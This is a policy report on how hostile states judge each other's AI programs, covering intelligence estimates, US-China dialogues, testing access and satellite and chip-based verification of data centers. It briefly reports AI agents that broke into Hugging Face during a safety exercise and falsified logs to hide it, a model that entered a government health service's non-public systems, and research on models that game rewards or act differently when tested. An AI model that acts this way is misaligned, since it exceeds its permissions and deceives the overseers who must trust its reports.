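# Losing sight of a rival's AI program: intelligence estimates and worst-case planning between hostile states

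## What a state needs to know about a rival's AI program

Governments that compete in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge each other's programs largely from outside. This judgment helps them decide how fast to build and how long to test before the next step. *Visibility* means how accurately one state can know another's AI capabilities, plans and safety practice. Some of it comes through cooperative channels, which exist only while the rival allows them. These are official dialogues, research visits and testing access, which is permission or practical ability to run one's own evaluations on the rival's models. The rest comes from unilateral collection, by satellites, intercepts, human sources or trade records, which doesn't require the rival's consent.

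In the 1950s, Americans feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, whose forces the US government could barely see. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle 2026) applies the comparison to China today. The United States and China are still talking, however. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, expected the two leaders to discuss AI again in Shenzhen that November. This report considers what would follow if such contacts ended.

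A state that is considering slowing its AI work needs to estimate its lead over its rival. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow their AI work only by as much as they lead China; if they slow by more, Chinese projects pull ahead. Suppose a government estimates its lead at six months, give or take three. If it slows down by four months, it may still be five months ahead or it may fall a month behind, and it cannot tell which. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that the policies on offer implied "the larger, the better".

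### Models, compute and weights

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify keep changing. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after newer American models passed it, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

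Developers train such a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the numbers inside it, its *weights*, until the outputs improve. *Training compute* is the total amount of calculation this takes. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models, though it has a stake in this claim because it also wants American chips kept away from its Chinese competitors. The finished model is a file of weights. A state that stole the file would have the model without having to train it, so its capability could rise overnight while its data centers looked the same. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, run and examine.

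A developer may also use a model internally for months before releasing it to the public, or never release it at all. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how the US government might run a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work), treats internal deployment as a separate checkpoint with its own assessment of catastrophic risk. Unreleased models limit what an outsider can learn from public rankings. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, but that figure compares only models the two sides have chosen to release.

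*Misaligned AI* is AI that pursues goals other than those its developers meant to give it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how this can happen by accident. Training often rewards a system for meeting a proxy for what people want, and capable systems find unintended ways to collect the reward. Good behavior in training also doesn't show why a system behaves that way, since many different goals can produce the same behavior then and different behavior later. Testing is of limited help because frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behavior. The size of the danger is disputed. The paper cites a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

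Looking for and correcting such faults takes staff, computing time and weeks of work. A developer that skips this work gets a usable model sooner and is worse off only if something goes wrong. Competition makes skipping it more tempting, because officials who come to think that losing to the rival is worse than an accident may accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner took a contrary view in 2024, arguing that a state that races hard and gets well ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety.

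### Existence, capability, purpose and safety

An outside government wants to know whether a program exists, how capable it is, what it is for, and how safely its developers run it. These questions get harder to answer roughly in that order.

It is relatively easy to learn that a rival has an AI program, because frontier work needs buildings, power, chips and skilled people. Each leaves a *signature*, a physical, commercial or human trace that an outsider can observe. Most of the companies also advertise. It is harder to detect a particular project inside a known building. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how far the uranium has been enriched. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that inspectors at an AI data center would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a forbidden one. It is also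 not always clear whose program a state has found. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states might reassure each other about powerful AI, cites research on Chinese military writers who studied AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, and consistently saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

A state can partly judge a rival's AI capability by testing its released models. But Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing measurements are imprecise and often off target. Inputs are a poor guide to capability. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet China's models are only about half a year behind. Copying may be part of the explanation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests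 on capabilities its developers extracted from American models; if so, test scores overstate what they could build unaided. Electricity figures, by contrast, can make China look stronger than it is. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and people cite this as a reason it will win, but Qian answers that power does little without advanced chips, which China lacks. More generally, Qian argues that observers mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities.

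CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI could be "neither discrete nor observable" and advises Washington to track both the inputs and the performance of frontier systems.

To judge the purpose of a rival's AI program, a state has to distinguish *capability*, what the rival could do, from *intention*, what it has decided or wishes to do. The same chips can train a system for factories or one meant to surpass human beings, and a government can change its mind without moving any chips. CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that the truth is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. It finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus as pushing Chinese developers to race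 along other axes of progress. If that is right, some of the decisions an American analyst wants to learn about may not have been made yet, so no intercept could reveal them.

Safety practice, meaning what a developer does to test, secure and control its models, is probably the hardest to see. A company that tests thoroughly in private can look identical from abroad to one that barely tests, and a well-written published policy proves little about either. Access to the finished model helps only in part, because testing it gives only indirect evidence of what the developer did in the laboratory. The House Homeland Security Committee also found that the behavior and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

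### What an intelligence estimate contains

Governments can observe little of this directly, so they work from *intelligence estimates*. An estimate is a judgment about something not directly observed, ideally given as a range with a stated confidence. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, gave the example of an airfield photographed by a reconnaissance aircraft in *Words of Estimative Probability*. The airfield's existence and location are close to indisputable fact, but its military purpose is an estimate. All the planes on it are military, many stand in protected bays, and the support area resembles those of known bases, yet this evidence makes the conclusion only about 90 percent certain. Similarly, a satellite picture can show that a Chinese data center exists, but the claim that a frontier model is being trained inside it is an estimate.

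Analysts should estimate a quantity, such as how many months behind a rival is, as a range, and an event as a probability. Expressing that probability in words causes trouble. In 1951 Kent's office...

described an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc as a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent's own figure, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, was around 65 to 35, which no reader could have worked out from the words.

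American agencies now tie the words to numbers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, fixed the bands in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015):

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
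| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst's confidence in a judgment depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it, not on how likely the event is. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, and a 2007 estimate on Iran shows why. It expressed "low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material. Jeffrey Lewis, on Arms Control Wonk (2008), asked how evidence that inspires so little confidence could make anything probable. The rule has not ended the confusion. According to the National Intelligence University, ODNI's directive never defined the confidence levels, and agencies have applied them inconsistently.

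A sound estimate also reports dissents. When agencies differ significantly, ODNI requires analysts to point this out to readers, so that a minister or president does not mistake a majority view for a settled one. The 2002 American estimate on Iraq, for instance, referred readers to an alternative view from the State Department's intelligence bureau next to its judgment of when Iraq might have a nuclear weapon.

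The same estimate shows how easily analysts can mistake a gap in their knowledge for a finding. If they have not seen a secret program, they still need evidence to conclude that there is none, such as a full account of where the rival's chips are and what they are being used for. In 2002 the agencies listed "We are not detecting portions of these weapons programs" among their high-confidence judgments, as the Senate's later inquiry noted under the heading *Explaining Uncertainties*. The agencies were assuming that the undetected portions existed. ODNI now asks analysts to state such assumptions openly and to explain what follows if they are wrong.

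### The causal claim in five steps

The worry about lost visibility is a chain of separate claims, each of which could fail while the others hold.

1. **Channels close.** Official dialogues end, researchers stop visiting, and neither side can test the other's models.
2. **Uncertainty widens.** Unilateral collection does not make up the loss, so the range of estimates that the evidence allows grows.
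3. **Planners take the high end.** They turn to *worst-case planning*: they choose their own program to meet the most dangerous rival that the evidence does not exclude.
4. **The state speeds up.** It begins *racing*, which means speeding up development, at a cost in safety or money, because of what it believes the rival is doing.
5. **Safety suffers and the rival responds.** Developers cut testing to save time, and the other state, seeing the acceleration, speeds up in turn.

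Steps two and three account for much of the effect, as a small example shows. Suppose analysts estimate that a rival is six months behind, with a range of five to seven. The channels close, and the range widens to between one and eleven months, but the best guess is still six. A planner who goes by the best guess changes nothing, while one who plans for the worst now prepares for a rival one month behind instead of five. This can happen without *threat inflation*, which is an estimate higher than the evidence available at the time supported, though inflation would make matters worse. An estimate that merely proves too high is not inflation.

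*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that misjudging a rival's progress can lead to carelessness. Several of the project's scientists later came to believe that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had caused its lack of caution, which extended to accepting a small risk of igniting the atmosphere at the Trinity test. These recollections are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that people inside such a project have drawn the connection.

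The second half of step five is a *security dilemma*, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and prompt a response. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing toward superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. They also expect racing to increase secrecy. If it does, the rival would respond partly by hiding more of its work, and the next estimates would start from a wider range.

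## What dialogues, researcher exchange and testing access reveal

The United States and China were opening official channels on AI in late 2026. They held talks in September, agreed to set up a line for reporting incidents, and scheduled another round for November. But foreigners' access to American models and chips was getting tighter that same year. Cooperative channels can evidently close one at a time, and the effect depends on which one closes, because each gives a government different information.

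### Official dialogue

Through dialogue, a government learns mainly about its rival's aims and, to a lesser degree, its safety practices. Officials can ask which risks worry the other side and who makes its decisions. They can't measure a model's abilities in a meeting, and nobody there has a reason to disclose a secret project.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Each side described its approach to AI risk. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a precedent noted in the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz.

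The AI talks at the Beijing summit in May 2026 focused on misuse by non-state actors. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the US and Chinese delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep them from exploiting the strongest models.

The talks then moved into the trade negotiations. On September 24, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, and their teams discussed AI's risks and public benefits, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

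Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced the agreement on a standing dialogue and an incident channel, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced in three sentences. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts one after the other, and they nearly match. However, the Chinese text calls the technology AI throughout, while the American text calls it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed on that term. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason to check any account of these meetings against the other side's version.

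On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release in the next round, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would bear directly on safety practice, but China's public summary of the dialogue didn't list testing among its topics, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

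Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, and the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). Trump told Fox News that they would work together on reasonable AI rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

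The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An analyst in either capital could learn from this what the leaders were willing to say, or to have said on their behalf, but almost nothing about how either military uses AI.

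UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round for November 27, but it is unclear whether it took place as planned. On November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Other contacts continued to grow. Defense officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in early November, and Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

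The two governments have exchanged views about risk. They have also promised to exchange testing practices, but there is no public record that they have done so.

Such a channel can close for reasons unrelated to its subject. American and Chinese officers have had an agreement since 1998 to meet about safety at sea and in the air. They held no meetings under it between August 2022, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. The AI dialogue is part of trade talks, and in September the leaders extended the trade truce by only two months, so a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan could end the dialogue too. Each government would then lose its chance to ask what the other meant by a new policy or an odd event, though it would lose little knowledge of the other's models because the dialogue supplied little.

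### The incident channel

An incident channel is meant to carry urgent facts about accidents. Events in 2026 show why one is needed. VOA reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI also disclosed that a model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, though it found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If those agents had entered a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion by American software and would have had to guess whether anyone ordered it.

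A prompt and credible message could settle that question. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that unauthorized access by an AI agent is a likely trigger for a warning. Before the channel can work, he said, each government needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents to it. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

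These details were still missing in November. Berkowitz (2026) had noted in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that nobody had said which incidents would qualify. In mid-November, EconoTimes found that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Bessent's speech on November 10 also left open whether the channel was working yet.

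Experts disagree about what the channel should cover. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects both sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson includes both deliberate attacks and unexpected behavior during research. Research accidents are harder to report because the alerts reveal more to a rival. An alert that an agent escaped its test environment, for example, also reveals what the agent can do and how well the developer contained it. A government may therefore prefer to stay silent, so a year without alerts would be poor evidence that no accidents had happened.

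### Researcher exchange

Researchers can learn things from each other that diplomats can't. Much of what makes a laboratory work is *tacit knowledge*, skill that practitioners have but haven't written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. The only ones that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one, rather than relying on written sources alone.

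In AI this includes knowing which training runs failed, how engineers rescued a run that was going wrong, and which tests a team skips when a launch is close. Papers mostly report what worked. Someone who spends a few months in a laboratory, or who has a former classmate there, picks up the rest in conversation. Exchange therefore helps outsiders judge capability. It also helps them judge purpose, because researchers like to talk about what they want to build. It is probably the best cooperative channel for learning about safety practice, because colleagues know whether a team takes its own safety policy seriously. It reveals little about secret projects, because their staff can't discuss them.

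A government doesn't automatically learn what its researchers know. An American scientist may understand a Chinese laboratory's habits well but not want to describe them to an intelligence agency. An agency that pressed for such descriptions would also give the other side a reason to stop the visits.

The flow of people between the United States and China was weakening well before 2026. Stanford University's AI Index found that AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only about 2 percent in 2021. The think tank MacroPolo tracked where top AI researchers work, using papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. China's share rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. The number of Chinese students in the United States, across all subjects, fell from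 about 373,000 in 2019–20 to about 266,000 in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education. These counts suggest that fewer people will have worked in both systems, though they don't measure how much anyone learned about a frontier laboratory.

Both governments have also limited research exchange. Since 2020 the United States has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy, which directs civilian technology to the armed forces. When the two countries renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they confined it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", but in August Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The Wall Street Journal reported in early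 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. NeurIPS added a second conference site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because many researchers struggled to get American visas.

When exchange ends, researchers can still read the rival's papers but can no longer talk to the people who wrote them. What they already know stays useful for a while, but it goes out of date quickly because the ranking of models changes within weeks. An expert who last visited a laboratory two years ago may still speak about it confidently, and a government short of better sources may rely on that expert too much.

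### Testing access

Testing access is the most direct of the cooperative channels for judging capability. How much it reveals depends on the terms.

An evaluator can use a public interface to give a model thousands of tasks and score the answers. The evaluator can also try to get the model to do things its developer forbids, which gives some evidence about its safeguards. But public models come with filters, so if a model declines to write code for a cyberattack, an outsider often can't tell whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. The developer can also see the questions, change the model between tests, or close the account.

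An agreement with the developer removes some of these obstacles. In August 2024 the American government's AI testing body signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Anthropic reported the next year that American and British government testers had worked with versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers with such access can measure what a model can do separately from what the public version permits. They can also learn something about how the company works by questioning its engineers. China and the United States have no comparable arrangement for each other's models.

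An evaluator without interface access or a testing agreement has to rely on published scores, other people's tests and any weights the developer has released. Chinese evaluators were moving toward this position before 2026. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its services, wherever they were based.

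In June 2026, a suspension cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This was a month after the Beijing summit and three months before the agreement on a dialogue, so testing access closed while diplomatic access was widening. A rule based on nationality also affects researchers from friendly countries, whose independent results could otherwise have served as a check on the developer's own. During such a suspension, a foreign government has to decide how much to trust the company's figures. Suppose its evaluators found that the last model they could test completed 40 percent of a set of difficult tasks, and the developer now claims 70 percent for a successor. The claim may be accurate, inflated to impress investors, or based on a test set-up that nobody outside can reproduce. Without access to the new model, the evaluators would have to widen their range of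 estimates for what it can do.

American evaluators can download many of the leading Chinese models, but Chinese evaluators cannot download the leading American ones. If testing access continues to shrink, Beijing's estimates of American capability may therefore lose more accuracy than Washington's estimates of Chinese capability.

### The case against these channels

Critics of talks with China argue that they reveal little and help a weaker rival slow the leader down or learn from it. Trump made this case after the September summit. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and added that a leader doesn't "open it up". Bessent had told CNBC in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead.

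The record so far supports the complaint that dialogue reveals little. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He thought cooperation was hard because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. But he also thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, according to VOA. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

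These replies defend dialogue as a way to understand intentions and handle accidents, and expecting more of it is a mistake. Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", about twice the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours gives for released models. Settling which estimate is right would take testing, because dialogue between officials could not do it.

A rival that tries to deceive visitors can still give itself away. In January 1991 American and British specialists toured Soviet laboratories that secretly belonged to a biological weapons program. Their hosts denied that the program existed, but what the visitors saw and the poor explanations they got convinced them that it did. However, a Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 had already told the British what to look for, and without him the tour might have reassured the visitors. A government that relies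 on cooperative channels alone is therefore much easier to fool.

The espionage objection is stronger against some channels than others. A meeting about thresholds for incident alerts gives away almost no technology, and Chan suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. A long research visit can transfer the tacit knowledge that a competitor most needs. Testing access can be even worse for the developer, because someone who can question a model at scale can also train a copy on its answers, the kind of extraction that the House Homeland Security Committee described. A leading state therefore has the most reason to close the channels that reveal the most about capability.

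## Signatures of a frontier AI program visible from outside

A government that has lost its cooperative channels can still learn a good deal about a rival's AI program from the equipment the program needs. The United States learned about Soviet bombers and missiles by photographing them from U-2 aircraft and Corona satellites. A large data center is easier to photograph than a missile but harder to interpret, because two sites with the same roofs and fans may be running very different software.

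### Chips

Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. Only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-speed memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex a project.

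With so few suppliers, sales records show where most chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Further work could probably trace all but about a million of these, which would put a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

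Trade records are weaker evidence of where chips are and who uses them. Weijers, Veld and Baker found that American companies operate 48 percent, by investment value, of 775 data center projects outside the United States. The records also cover only sellers who share them. If Washington stopped all chip sales to China, Chinese developers would rely more on domestic factories and smugglers, and Nvidia's customer list would reveal less about them. Data centers also need many specialized components besides chips, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, and analysts could still use records kept by the companies that sell them.

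### Buildings, power and heat

Large data centers are visible from orbit. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains how to recognize *hyperscale* sites, which have a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW). In images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better, the main hall usually appears as the largest building in the area, with a flat, pale roof. Power and cooling equipment distinguishes it from a warehouse, which can look similar but has only trucks and loading bays along its edges. A data center has substations, which often look like gray lots full of thin steel frames, and backup generators in tight rows along its walls. It also has cooling towers with a few large fans on top, or chillers, which are boxes with many small fans.

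The study lists eight stages of construction: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning. An analyst can compare the stage a site has reached with the company's account of its progress.

FAS used satellite images to check a developer's claims about a data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced the 100 MW site in October 2024. An image from the day before the announcement confirmed that work had begun, and one from May 2024 showed two construction yards. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures", its claim was about four months early. The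 company had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the opening of the first phase to December 2026.

FAS examined whether images can reveal power capacity at Colossus, the Memphis data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built. Three substations serve the site. The local utility had published capacities of 8 MW for one and 150 MW for another. The third was about as large as the 150 MW one, so the study inferred a similar capacity, which the utility's announcements broadly confirmed. The total was about 300 MW. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at roughly 200 to 500 MW. The substation estimate was more precise because the utility had already published the capacity of a comparable substation, which a Chinese grid company need not do.

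Aerial photographs of Colossus from spring 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines on a site with permission for 15, an excess xAI had not announced. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

Both cases involved sites whose locations were already public, so they are evidence that imagery can check claims about a known site, but not that an analyst could find an unknown one. FAS itself thinks satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch because the buildings can look too generic.

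Electricity use is another way to find large AI data centers. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 MW. Data centers also draw power at a steady rate day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. However, cryptocurrency mines and some factories do the same. American officials have identified 137 mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Detailed consumption records belong to the utility, so a foreign government would usually need espionage to get them.

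Heat can show whether a finished site is running. In 2025 the British company SatVu released a thermal image, with a resolution of 3.5 meters, of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) said the image showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. SatVu sells such images, so its claim needs independent testing, but an ordinary photograph can't show the difference.

Network links are a less reliable sign. High-capacity fiber between two sites may mean a developer plans to train a single model across them. But a method from Google DeepMind cuts the bandwidth needed for such training about a hundredfold, at least for models with billions of parameters, so an analyst who sees only modest links can't conclude that the sites work separately.

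### People

A secret project also needs staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies could look for covert AI work by examining hiring and chip rentals and by interviewing researchers and people close to them. Hiring records might show that a company with no public AI products has recruited specialists in large-scale training. Small projects leave fewer hiring traces because they employ fewer people.

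A halt in publication can be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb in secret. This inference is weaker in AI, because companies withhold research for commercial reasons. It would be stronger if several researchers with complementary skills stopped publishing at about the same time and moved to the same city.

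Travel restrictions are similarly ambiguous. Chinese authorities stopped the two founders of the AI startup Manus from leaving the country, according to The Spectator Australia. The restriction suggests that Beijing considers such people valuable, but not that it has given them secret work.

### From cooling equipment to computing power

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment gives some indication of how many chips it can run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute makes this estimate. Its staff identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure features such as the number and diameter of the fans. They then use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The next step gives the *IT power*, which is the power available to the computing equipment:

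IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch then estimates the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

These last two overheads cover the memory, networking and other equipment that draws power alongside the chips. Epoch often doesn't know which chips a site contains, so it infers the type from the owner's purchases and assumes chips enter service about three months after their sale. It then converts the total into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's theoretical speed.

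Epoch estimates that its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Based on product specifications, the cooling model could be off by as much as a factor of two, though Epoch hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of it. But Epoch tuned the model partly on those same figures, so it may be less accurate for an unfamiliar site.

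The model's estimate can also be badly wrong if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious external cooling fans, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

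By late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. An earlier edition covered 15 percent, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

These figures are global, and coverage of China is much thinner. Most of the sites are in the United States, and the two foreign ones that Epoch's overview names are both in Malaysia. *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), another public survey, by the intelligence company Strider and SCSP, an American nonprofit that promotes competitiveness in technology, includes a map of AI data centers in China. But Epoch's method gets much of its accuracy from building permits, company statements and utility announcements, which American law or commercial habit makes public.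 An analyst studying China would often have to do without them. The buildings also differ, since Chinese substations are often indoors.

### A worked estimate

Suppose an analyst has images of a foreign site that resembles Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The analyst doesn't know who owns the site but wants to estimate how much training it could do in 100 days. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the Omaha site's IT power at 237 MW across three buildings. Dividing and multiplying that figure by Epoch's factor of 1.4 gives a range of 169 to 332 MW.

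The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt depends on the age of the chips. Omaha's three buildings each have 79 MW, but Epoch credits the first with 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second with 48,000 and the newest with 111,000. The low estimate therefore uses the ratio from the oldest building, and the high estimate uses the ratio from the newest.

The analyst must also assume what share of the chips the owner would assign to a training run and what share of their theoretical speed those chips would reach. Chips never run at full speed throughout a run, because they wait for data and for each other. The table uses illustrative values for both shares.

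| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 169 MW | 237 MW | 332 MW |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 506 | 840 | 1,405 |
| H100-equivalents on site | 86,000 | 199,000 | 466,000 |
| Share assigned to the run | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Share of theoretical speed | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Operations in 100 days | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |

The last row is the product of the three rows above it, the speed of an H100 (about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) and the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. The high result is about 22 times the low one, although no single assumption varies by more than a factor of three.

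This range is too wide for an ordinary estimate, because the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the four errors were independent and each range covered 80 percent of cases, a combined range with the same coverage would span only about a factor of five. A planner who combines every high value would prepare for about four times the middle estimate, without inventing or exaggerating any single number.

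The width of this range can matter for policy. Two of the proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ operations. The middle estimate is below that limit and the high estimate is three times the limit, so the analyst could not confidently say whether the site was large enough to break the rule in 100 days.

### What the physical trace leaves out

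The calculation covers only what a site could do, so the analyst still has to find out how its owner is using it. Epoch says it sometimes can't tell who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, even after a thorough analysis, because developers often rent capacity under secret contracts. The same chips may be used to train a frontier model, to answer customers' questions, or for both at different hours.

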